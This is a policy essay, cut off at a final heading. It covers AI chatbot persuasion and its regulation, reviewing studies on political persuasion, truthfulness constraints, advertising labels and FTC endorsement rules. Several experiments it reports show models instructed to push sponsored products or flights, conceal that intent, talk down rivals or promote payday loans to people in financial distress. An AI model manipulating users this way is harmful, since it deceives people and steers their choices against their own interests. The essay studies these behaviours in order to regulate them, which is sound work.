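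In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. That is small but larger than the usual effect of political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai put at less than one percentage point of vote choice. In later experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, people moved roughly 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Few of the American participants changed how they planned to vote.

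Some of the same researchers tested AI models against skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The models, among them Claude Opus 4.1, still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. When the researchers later made the models write at human speed and length, the advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

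That study also has the longest follow-up. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation appears to have little lasting effect, though nobody has yet measured the effect of repeated conversations.

Changing someone's opinion is quite different from getting them to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition.

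All these participants were volunteers in online studies, and most received payment for their time. Outside a study, people can close the window, so the experiments are poor evidence of how often a campaign could get ten minutes of someone's attention, though they are good evidence of what a model can do with it.

### More persuasive and less accurate

The models in the 2025 experiments were persuasive mostly because of how much information they gave. The most effective of eight strategies was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

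Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, then sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as one version of GPT-4o. A code that bound only the leading developers would not stop a campaign from using this method.

The researchers then checked the 466,769 claims. About 81% were accurate overall, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. David Rand, who co-wrote both 2025 studies, told Science News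 that a model that needs a lot of facts will eventually run out of good ones.

However, the falsehoods do not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers instructed one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is encouraging for anyone who wants accurate chatbots, because a campaign would lose little persuasive power by keeping its claims accurate. But a rule against false claims might also leave most of the influence in place.

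### Could a truthfulness rule work where a fairness rule could not?

Under its old rules, the ASA had to judge whether a poster had treated a politician fairly, which the politician's supporters and opponents will rarely agree on. A regulator is better suited to judging factual claims, such as whether unemployment rose last year. Models persuade largely by making checkable claims, so a rule about truth would apply to the claims they rely on.

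*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to such a rule. The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points. In a further experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The increase in belief fell to 4.6 points, and the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of these conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all. The instruction hardly changed its ability to argue people out of conspiracy theories.

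The conspiracy theory result is the best evidence that a truthfulness rule could do some good, and a developer could adopt one now. But about nine in ten of the theories were false, so a model restricted to the truth had few arguments for them. An ordinary political position usually has respectable evidence behind it, so a model could keep arguing for it without breaking the rule. The petition experiments suggest another gap. Arguing from information about the issue was the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, and some of the better ones, such as helping people plan when and how they would act, need no factual claims.

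True statements can also mislead. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations with the unrestricted GPT-4o, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 11.5 points. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context. Advertising regulators already deal with misleading omissions, but in politics, deciding which omissions matter comes close to deciding who is right, so enforcing the rule about truth starts to require judgments about fairness again.

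Somebody would have to judge complaints, and the 1999 objection applies here with some force. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. An impartial judge would therefore uphold more complaints against one side, and that side would call the judge biased. Advertisers accept adverse rulings partly because the same body will soon rule against their competitors too, but a party that loses an election has less reason to wait for that.

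The judge could avoid some of this by examining how a developer instructs and tests its models instead of ruling on individual election claims. It could require a model to meet the same accuracy threshold whichever party it was arguing for, and check samples of its output automatically. In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. A developer might also have to hold evidence for claims its model makes routinely, as advertisers do. Someone would still have to choose the fact-checker and settle disputed cases, but they could make those decisions well before an election and apply them to every party alike.

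### Warnings, which need no judge of truth

The Advertising Association has mentioned the more modest idea that political advertisements could carry a "health warning" that nobody has checked their claims against the advertising code. There is evidence that a similar warning works for chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants, before a political conversation with a chatbot, that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's opinions by about half. Also telling them which way the model would argue made no significant further difference.

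A warning treats all parties alike, but it may weaken true claims as well as false ones. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. The correction was 28% less effective when they first told people that the model was biased against their party. That message was more hostile than the general warning, but a campaign could easily use one like it to make its supporters less receptive to accurate corrections.

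### Should accurate argument have any limits?

One can also argue that persuasion by accurate argument needs no limit. Democracy depends on people changing their minds when they hear better evidence. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle describes this ideal as the "unforced force of the better argument". If a chatbot talks someone out of a false belief about vaccines, it would be odd to complain that the chatbot was too persuasive. Cheap advocacy could also help a small charity compete with a rich lobby. Anthropic's rules on how Claude may persuade come close to this view.

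This seems right for a single conversation in which the user knows who chose the chatbot's aim. A limit on how persuasive a true argument may be would be hard to write and harder to defend. But Argyle adds the condition that people must be able to consider reliable information about many positions, and they are not well placed to check whether information is reliable during a conversation. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt it had lied to them (a correlation of 0.05).

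The condition is also harder to meet when one company's model talks to a large part of the electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Such a model might make only true claims but give millions of people one party's best arguments and present the other party's badly or not at all. A regulator could detect this only by comparing how the model argued for each side across many conversations.

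## Labels on native advertising and on paid recommendations in chatbots

In Orchinik and Rand's political experiment, a warning that language models can present information selectively cut a chatbot's effect on people's opinions by about half. Advertising regulators mostly rely on much shorter labels, such as the word "Ad" beside the paid content. A label can help people notice that content is paid persuasion (recognition) and be less moved by it (resistance). Most labelling rules are designed for recognition, on the assumption that people who recognise an advertisement can guard against its influence. That assumption is reasonable for a banner but doubtful for a chatbot that argues for a product.

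### What the FTC asks of a label

Under the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015), an advertisement is deceptive if its "net impression" misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source. The net impression includes layout, images and style as well as words, so a labeled advertisement can still be deceptive. The label is adequate only if reasonable consumers recognize the advertisement as advertising. Even if most of them recognize it, the FTC can object if the advertisement misleads a significant minority.

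The FTC already took this view in 1967, when it considered a newspaper column that advertised local restaurants in the style of a feature article, naming the chef and describing how the kitchen prepared a meal. It suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" nearby in clear type, but added that some advertisements copy an article so exactly that the caption is "meaningless and incapable of curing the deception". In 2011 it sued over weight-loss websites that imitated news reports. Some of the sites carried "Advertorial" in small print along the top border.

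Labels must use simple, unequivocal words. According to Dorsey & Whitney's *Going Native?* (2016), FTC staff suggest "Ad", "Advertisement", "Paid Advertisement" or "Sponsored Advertising Content", and warn against "Promoted" and "Presented by X" because they are ambiguous.

People must also learn that something is an advertisement before they engage with it. In the 1970s, encyclopaedia salespeople got into homes by posing as surveyors or by delivering gifts, and the FTC ordered them to show a card stating their purpose before they went in. Similarly, if a headline looks like news, a label on the page it links to is not enough. For infomercials, which are programme-length television commercials, FTC orders usually require the words "PAID ADVERTISEMENT" at the start and each time viewers hear how to order.

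A label also has to appear wherever the content does. Readers may reach a paid article without seeing the labelled link on the magazine's front page, so FTC staff want a label on both the link and the article. If the article has social media sharing buttons, the advertiser should make sure that the shared link doesn't look like a link to an ordinary article.

Some advertisements need no label because their content makes it clear that they are advertisements. FTC staff give the example of a running shoe advertised with a slogan on a financial news site. An advertisement needs a label more as its format and topic become more like those of the surrounding content. A paid recommendation inside a chatbot's answer to "Which running shoes should I buy?" has the same format and topic as the rest of the answer, so it needs a label about as much as any advertisement could.

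The industry's own guidelines are looser. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association for online advertising, published a *Native Advertising Playbook* in 2013. Under it, publishers should disclose that someone has paid, in text large and visible enough for people to notice, but they can choose the words. When FTC staff recommended particular words two years later, the IAB objected that there was no compelling evidence that some terms worked better than others. The objection was fair at the time, but later research has mostly supported the FTC's choices.

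### How search labels faded

FTC staff first advised search engines on labelling in 2002, in a reply to the consumer group Commercial Alert. The staff reasoned that people expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so a result whose placement was paid for needs a clear and prominent label. In June 2013 the staff wrote to the search companies again, because the features that distinguished advertisements from other results had become less noticeable.

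Google's later changes mostly went the same way. By the end of 2013 it had replaced the shaded background behind its advertisements with a small yellow "Ad" tag on each one. In 2016 the tag turned green, matching the web address next to it, and by 2020 it was plain black text. Google kept the label throughout, and no single change was dramatic.

A search engine earns money from a click on an advertisement whether or not the person knew it was one. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label* notes that the wording and position of labels can greatly affect how often people click. A company that tests many designs and keeps the most profitable one could therefore end up with faint labels even if nobody there intends to mislead.

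ChatGPT labelled its advertisements "Sponsored" when they launched in February 2026, and *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, by the advertising industry body NAI, describes the same labelling in May. Search Engine Roundtable then reported that OpenAI had changed the word to "Ad" and moved it from the top left of the box to the right-hand side of the individual advertisement. Its writer checked and saw the new version too. SEO Day's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026) recorded the change on 29 June.

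The new word is an improvement, since CAP regards "Sponsored" as too ambiguous and FTC staff recommend "Ad", but the new position may be less noticeable. It is also unclear whether everyone sees the same version. Farnham and colleagues still gave the label as "Sponsored" after the British launch in August, and OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says only that advertisements are "clearly labeled".

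A regulator could prevent this kind of drift by setting a target for recognition instead of approving a design. The developer would have to show that, say, nine in ten ordinary users can tell which part of the screen is advertising, and repeat the test whenever it changed the label. This would fit the FTC's standard, which depends on what consumers perceive. The testing should not cost much, because a developer that sells advertising probably tests its designs on users anyway.

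### How often people recognise an advertisement

In an experiment on native advertising published in 2016, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 adults a paid article in the style of a news story. Only 17, or 7%, recognised it as advertising. Participants were more likely to recognise it when the label included the word "advertising" or "sponsored" than when it used a vaguer phrase such as "brand voice". In a second experiment, which used eye tracking, readers were more likely to look at a label in the middle of the article than at one above it.

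The FTC's staff tested their own advice in a study published in 2017. According to Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are*, they tracked the eye movements of 48 people looking at eight sets of web pages, four from search engines and four from media sites with native advertising. One group saw the advertisements in roughly their original form, and the other saw versions whose labels the staff had improved. National Law Review's *Reading Between Blurred Lines* lists the changes, which included replacing "Sponsored" with "Ad" and altering the colours, fonts and background shading. The FTC concluded that such changes can make people much more likely to recognise an advertisement, but the study had too few participants to show how much each change contributed.

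Much better evidence on wording comes from ASA-commissioned research on influencers. The ASA's contractor surveyed 1,900 people in the UK aged 13 and over. Respondents scrolled through a simulated TikTok or Instagram feed that mixed influencer advertisements with brand advertisements, genuine reviews and editorial posts. They pressed a button to classify each post as "definitely an ad", "maybe an ad" or "not an ad". The researchers edited the labels on eight real influencer posts so that different people saw the same post under different conditions. The nine conditions included "AD", "#ad", "Paid Partnership", "#gifted", "#thanks" and no label.

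ASA's *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2025) found that respondents were sure that a brand advertisement was an advertisement 74% of the time, compared with 54% for influencer advertisements. The labels "Paid Partnership", "Commission Paid" and the versions of "Ad" worked best, while "#gifted" and "#thanks" often did no better than no label.

ASA's *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that the share of respondents who were sure a post was an advertisement also varied from 30% to 83%, depending on the post. People looked first for cues in the content, such as a sales pitch or repeated mentions of a brand, and a label helped most when the post resembled ordinary content. They missed some advertisements and mistook some genuine reviews for advertising. About half of the online population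 said they were confident at spotting influencer advertising, but this confidence did not reliably translate into accurate answers.

These respondents knew they were supposed to spot advertisements, whereas nobody had told Wojdynski and Evans's readers to look for any. That probably explains much of the gap between 54% and 7%, and someone scrolling through a real feed is likely to notice fewer advertisements than the ASA's figures suggest. Even in the ASA's test, more than a quarter of respondents failed to identify influencer advertising as advertising at all, which would easily count as a significant minority under the FTC's standard.

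The findings about wording should apply to a box below a chatbot's answer. The findings about content are less reassuring for advertising inside the answer, because a capable model can avoid the "salesy" tone that gave many of the influencers away.

### Recognition without resistance

Labels on ordinary sponsored content seem to produce some resistance. Martin Eisend and colleagues (2020) combined the results of many experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*. Disclosure made people more likely to recognise and resist advertising, and it lowered their opinion of the brand and the source.

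Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested $20.16 if their conflict of interest stayed secret, and $24.16 if they had to disclose it. Guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. The advisers may have felt that disclosure entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have expected the discount and tried to offset it.

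Telling people that AI wrote a message appears not to make them resist it. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, which moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Some participants were told that an AI model had written the text, some that a human expert had, and others saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved. This isn't very surprising, since readers who learn that a machine wrote an argument still don't know who wanted it written or what it leaves out. An "AI-generated" label is useful against fake photographs, but it is a poor substitute for disclosing that someone paid for the message.

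### A bookshop experiment with paid steering

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most direct test of labels on a chatbot's paid recommendations. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

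Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to one of five leading models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The chatbot displayed its recommendations in a swipeable carousel. Detection accuracy in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

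| Condition | How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | At the top of the results, unlabelled | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | First in the carousel, with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | As above, with a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
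| Chat, hidden persuasion | The model also had instructions to conceal its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. There was a large increase when the chatbot's replies included arguments for the sponsored books, and the effect was about the same for all five models.

The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disclosure may still have had an effect, because the researchers planned the study to detect differences of about 10 points, and their margin of error ranges from a reduction of roughly 12 points to no reduction. They also ran the disclosure condition about two weeks after the one they compared it with, and they never tested the label without the warning. Even a 12-point reduction would have left the chatbot far more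 persuasive than the search page.

Concealment lowered the chatbot's success rate from 61.2% to 40.7%. That was still nearly twice the rate for search, and fewer than 15% of participants reported noticing any bias. A company that feared complaints might well accept the lower success rate to make the bias harder to notice.

The 35.1% detection rate seems oddly low for people who saw labels throughout, but the researchers asked whether the chatbot had been biased, and some participants may have noticed the labels without thinking of the conversation as biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest something similar. Their best evidence comes from the end of the experiment, when participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been doing, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in every persuasion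 condition. This included the condition with labels, where participants reacted as if the explanation were new to them.

The harm to these participants was probably small. Participants whom the chatbot persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, and most who kept a book still did so after learning the truth. Since the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, many were presumably as good as the alternatives. The study covers one kind of cheap product in one short session, and participants did not have to spend their own money. People might be more careful when choosing a pension, but a real advertiser could choose whom to target, and users might trust a familiar assistant more.

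### Why a label marks a product but not an argument

The chatbots' methods help to explain why the label did so little. Salvi and colleagues compared how the models described sponsored and unsponsored books within the same conversation. The models praised the sponsored books and tied them to the reader's stated tastes. They also talked down the unsponsored books, adding caveats to them far more often or describing them only briefly and flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models rarely fabricated anything outright.

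Talking down the unsponsored books, by adding more caveats or describing them more perfunctorily, was also the best predictor that a reader would choose a sponsored one. Personalisation was the next best predictor. Praise, which the models gave to almost every sponsored book, did not predict the choice. The models chose their own tactics, so these findings are only correlations. A hesitant reader, for example, might have prompted more caveats and also been easier to persuade.

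Suppose a chatbot recommends running shoes to someone who wants a cheap pair for long distances. It writes five warm sentences about cushioning and marathon training for the Stride 4, which it labels as sponsored. It describes an unsponsored rival, the Corran 2, only as "decent, though some runners find the heel stiff". Both descriptions may be true. The user sees the label and discounts the praise for the Stride 4, but has no reason to discount the remark about the Corran 2's heel, which is unlabeled and seems neutral. To correct for the payment properly, the user would need to know what the chatbot would have written about the Corran 2 if nobody had paid.

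The persuasion in a printed newspaper advertisement is confined to the advertisement, so a reader who recognises it can ignore it and trust the rest of the page as much as before. In a conversation, payment can affect which options the chatbot mentions, which follow-up questions it asks and how much it writes about each product, which leaves the conversation biased even if the user ignores everything labelled.

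One answer would be to label the whole conversation with a notice such as "We are paid to recommend some of these products, and this may affect how we describe the others." This would at least be accurate. It would also be closer to the warning that worked in Orchinik and Rand's political experiment, which described how a model might argue, than to the bookshop warning, which told participants only that the chatbot would promote some products. Nobody appears to have tried the fuller notice in a shopping conversation, and it deserves a test. But users who believed it could not tell which remarks to discount, so they could only distrust all of them or go elsewhere. The FTC's 1967 warning about captions that cannot cure a deception seems to apply here.

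Labels did not make the chatbots exaggerate more, although disclosure had done so with the human advisers. The models used nearly the same tactics with and without labels. Occasionally they used the disclosure to sell a book, by presenting the sponsorship as a sign of its quality or relevance. If a developer trained its model to maximise sales under a labelling rule, the model might learn to compensate for the label without anyone intending it.

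### Advertisements inside the answer

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that labels and placement affect each other when advertisements are inserted into chatbot answers. The researchers took 258 conversations and put the same short advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without a "Sponsored" marker. People compared the versions in pairs, making 18,576 judgments. Overall, they tended to like more visible positions less, and the marker shifted their preference towards the end of the answer.

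This suggests that a labelling rule would push developers towards the layout ChatGPT already uses, with the advertisement below the answer, because labelled advertisements annoy people least there. Developers have less reason to move an unlabelled advertisement out of the answer. The participants judged finished texts rather than choosing products, so the study does not measure how much any version would have influenced them.

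*Ads that Talk Back* (2025), an experiment by Brian Tang and colleagues, shows why a developer might be tempted to hide advertising. They had 179 people use a chatbot that in some conditions worked advertisements into its replies. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements, and many preferred the replies with hidden ones. Those who learned about the advertising found the chatbot manipulative and less trustworthy.

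### Asking the chatbot for a table

Users may be able to partly protect themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model acts as a travel-booking assistant instructed to favour certain sponsoring airlines. A simulated customer wants to fly to Mumbai and can choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700 on a comparable schedule.

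Ten freely available models recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53.0%. When the researchers added a sentence to the customer's message asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1.0% for the ten models and zero for the OpenAI models. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser reduced the ten models' rate only to 20.1%.

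The result is impressive, but it is partly due to the request itself. A customer who asks for the cheapest acceptable flight has already decided what matters, so the model only has to compare two prices. No equivalent instruction exists for choosing a novel, and asking for "the cheapest acceptable" mattress or pension is risky. The customer also has to suspect steering before thinking to make the request. A regulator could ask developers to provide the table by default, though a model could still choose which features to include.

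The researchers also tested an instruction that the company could give the model. Telling GPT-4o to act in the customer's interest, while leaving the sponsorship in its instructions, reduced its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. That is a useful reduction, but roughly a quarter of customers would still have been advised to pay about twice as much for a similar flight.

In another part of the study, the simulated user was in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the ten others did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any mention of the lenders or of payday loans as promotion, so these figures may slightly overstate the problem. Still, someone who urgently needs cash is unlikely to ask for a comparison of options, and a label would probably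 not help them much.

### Which labelling rules transfer to chatbots

The rules need little adaptation for an advertisement that appears separately below a chatbot's answer. The label should say "Ad" or "Advertisement", and people should see it before they click. If the user asks the chatbot to discuss the advertisement, which ChatGPT allows through a menu, the discussion should keep the label too.

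Sponsored Agents, the chatbots that businesses pay for within ChatGPT, need a rule closer to the one for infomercials. Users can easily forget a single label at the start of a long conversation, especially if they return to it the next day. The agent could repeat the disclosure whenever it recommends a product or asks for an order. The encyclopaedia case suggests that when a conversation starts as ordinary help and turns into a sales pitch, the disclosure should come before the help starts. In spoken conversations, the chatbot would have to say the disclosure aloud. FTC orders already require audio disclosures at a volume and speed that ordinary listeners can follow.

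It is harder to keep a label attached to a chatbot's answer than to an article. People copy parts of an answer into messages or ask another model to summarise it, and either step removes a visual badge. Putting the disclosure in the text itself would help with copying, although a user or a second model could still cut it out.

A label on paid steering within an answer is better than nothing because it gives the user a reason to look elsewhere and a regulator something to check. The bookshop experiment suggests that a label probably wouldn't protect most people who stayed.

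### Keeping payment out of the answer

The alternative is to keep payment from influencing the answer. Salvi and colleagues recommend a mandatory separation of recommendations from commercial objectives. They have not tested this as a safeguard, but the placement-only condition in their experiment came close to it. In that condition, sponsored books appeared first in the carousel and the model described every book neutrally. People chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, compared with 55.5% when the model argued for the sponsored books under a label, so removing the sales instruction reduced sponsored choices far more than disclosing it did.

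Advertisements separated from a chatbot's answer still need labels. Hardly anyone in the separated condition noticed the paid placement, and sponsored books still did slightly better than chance. Separation protects the answer from paid influence, while a label identifies the advertisement beside it.

OpenAI says it already runs advertisements on separate systems from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers, and that by default ChatGPT cannot see which advertisements a user receives. However, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching advertisements, and also uses a language model to read the chat and nominate candidates. This may raise privacy concerns, but it doesn't bias the answer as long as no information from the advertising system reaches the model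 that writes it.

Advertising could still influence a chatbot's answers through training. Suppose a developer noticed that answers mentioning specific products led to more clicks on the advertisements below, and trained its model to write more of them. Advertising revenue would then have shaped the answers, even though the model received no advertisements or information about who had paid. A rule separating advertising from answers therefore has to cover training objectives and data as well as the information the model receives during a conversation. It should also cover answers about the sponsor's rivals, so that a developer could not leave answers about the paid product unchanged and have the model add caveats to the others.

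Such a rule would be easier to check than the fairness of any one recommendation. An auditor could inspect the model's instructions for mentions of sponsors and look at what the developer rewarded during training. The auditor could also ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertisements and compare many answers. ChatGPT's free plan offers a version without advertisements, which would make a convenient comparison if both versions used the same model.

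The drawback of separation is that it bans a way of making money, whereas a label only discloses it. A small developer without an advertising business might depend on commissions from the shops it recommends, and some users might prefer a free, biased adviser to an honest one they have to pay for. Separation also makes little sense for some chatbots. If a shoe manufacturer puts an assistant on its own website, customers expect it to recommend the manufacturer's shoes, and the manufacturer's name at the top of the page is enough disclosure. The same assistant inside a general-purpose chatbot would need a label throughout. The case for separation is strongest where a developer invites people to treat its chatbot as an independent adviser, because those users have the least reason to discount what it writes about competitors.

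## Endorsement rules and how often they are obeyed

Advisers who look independent but take money from sellers existed long before chatbots, and American regulators have written detailed guidance about them. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, explain when a recommender must reveal a tie to a seller and when revealing it is not enough. The Guides describe how the FTC interprets the general ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. They are not law, so the agency still has to prove in each case that someone broke that section. They consist mostly of short worked examples, more than 50 of them, so it is fairly easy to look for the one closest to a chatbot.

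### What turns an opinion into an endorsement

The Guides apply only when a seller is involved in some way. Someone who buys dog food with her own money and praises it online has not made an endorsement in the FTC's sense. If the manufacturer then features her review on its home page, the featured review becomes an endorsement, even though she has no connection with the company. If she had joined a programme that sends people free products in return for reviews, her praise would have been an endorsement from the start.

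To count as an endorsement, a message must also seem to the audience to express the view of someone other than the advertiser. An unknown announcer who praises a painkiller in a commercial is not an endorser, because viewers understand that the announcer speaks for the drug company. A famous racing driver who praises a brand of tyres is an endorser, because many viewers will assume that the driver believes the praise.

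In 2023 the FTC widened its definition of an endorser to include anything that "could be or appear to be" an individual, group or institution. According to the FTC's notice adopting the revision, the new wording covers virtual influencers, writers of fake reviews and organisations that do not exist.

Endorsements must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or actual experience, and they cannot contain a claim that the advertiser could not legally make itself. If an advertisement presents someone as a user of the product, that person must have used it.

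### Which connections an endorser must disclose

An endorser must disclose a material connection if a significant minority of the audience does not expect it. Viewers expect a film star to be paid for praising the taste of a food in a television commercial, so the star need not disclose the fee, whether it is a million dollars or a royalty on each sale. They also expect a doctor in a commercial for an anti-snoring product to be paid a reasonable fee. They probably do not expect the doctor to own part of the company or take a percentage of sales, so the advertisement must disclose either. If the same doctor recommends the product on social media, the doctor must disclose even an ordinary fee, because people there are more likely to expect an independent professional opinion.

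The disclosure has to convey the nature of the connection but does not have to state its size. One commenter wanted influencers to publish their fees, and the FTC replied that it was not convinced that people are generally misled by not knowing the amount. A partial disclosure can still mislead, as when a reviewer mentions receiving a 99-cent app for free but not the $50 that came with it.

Another commenter asked the FTC to make marketers prove that their audience already understood a connection. The agency answered that it bears the burden of proof in a Section 5 case and cannot shift it. An industry code could shift that burden, because companies that join a voluntary scheme can agree to bear it. This would be useful in a code on chatbots, since a developer can find out what its users understand far more easily than a regulator can.

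### What "clear and conspicuous" requires

A disclosure must be hard to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. If the endorsement is spoken, the disclosure must be spoken too, and an online disclosure must be unavoidable. An influencer fails this test by naming a sponsor only on a profile page or in the part of a post hidden until the reader clicks "more". The FTC judges the disclosure from the viewpoint of the people the advertisement targets, so an advertisement aimed at people who cannot read English needs a disclosure in their own language.

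Viewers can join a live stream at any time, so FTC staff advise streamers to repeat an endorsement disclosure periodically or keep it on screen throughout. They also reject a single home-page notice that manufacturers provide many of the products for free, partly because readers may never see it and partly because they can't tell from it which products were free. A general warning at the start of a chatbot conversation that payment may affect some recommendations would therefore probably not satisfy the FTC alone.

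### Payments that no disclosure can cure

The most important example for chatbots is a website that ranks wireless headphones and takes money from manufacturers for higher positions. The FTC regards these rankings as deceptive whether or not the site claims to be objective. Disclosing the payments would not help, "because the payments actually determine the headphones' relative rankings". The operator is liable, and the manufacturer that pays may be too. If the site instead earned commissions on links but did not let them affect the order, a clear disclosure would be enough.

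Under the Guides, a manufacturer that pays buyers $20 each for positive reviews deceives readers even if every reviewer discloses the payment, because buyers are paid only if they praise the product. Disclosure is enough if reviewers are free to write negative reviews.

The dividing line is whether the payment determines the content. Labels had only a weak effect in the bookshop experiment, which gives some reason to think this is the right line for chatbots.

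### Brand, endorser, agency and platform

Under the Guides, several parties can be responsible for the same endorsement, and one party's failure does not excuse the others. The brand has the heaviest duties. It should tell its endorsers what they may claim and what they must disclose, monitor what they publish, and act when they do not comply. It can be liable even when the endorser is not. In one example, a drug company shows a dermatologist a sound study of its acne treatment but withholds a larger, better one that found no significant benefit. The company is liable when the dermatologist calls the treatment clinically proven, but the dermatologist is not, having had no reason to know of the larger study.

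Endorsers are responsible for statements they know or should know are deceptive, and for failing to disclose their connections to the advertiser. Advertising agencies, review brokers and similar intermediaries can be liable for spreading endorsements that lack the required disclosures, or for hiring and directing endorsers who leave them out.

FTC staff place ultimate responsibility on the influencer and the brand rather than the platform, even when the influencer relies on a disclosure tool that the platform supplies. When the FTC proposed its revision in 2022, its chair, Lina Khan, said that inadequate tools might "leave platforms themselves open to liability". The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2022) objected that the proposed text did not make clear who would be responsible for a poor tool. The final Guides include an example of a faint built-in label that fails the test, but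 do not mention the platform's liability for it.

British rules also hold both the brand and the influencer responsible. The ASA expects platforms to prevent undisclosed advertising and remove it when it appears, which is more than FTC staff ask of them.

FTC staff expect to act mainly against advertisers and their agencies. They think one rogue influencer is unlikely to lead to a case against a company with a reasonable programme of training and monitoring. They see no practical way to monitor Instagram Stories and other posts that vanish within a day in real time, so they tell brands to approve them beforehand. A brand could not approve chatbot answers beforehand, because the model writes each one on the spot for one reader. It could, however, insist on testing the model with a large set of shopping questions before agreeing to pay for recommendations.

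### The fake review rule and the Rytr order

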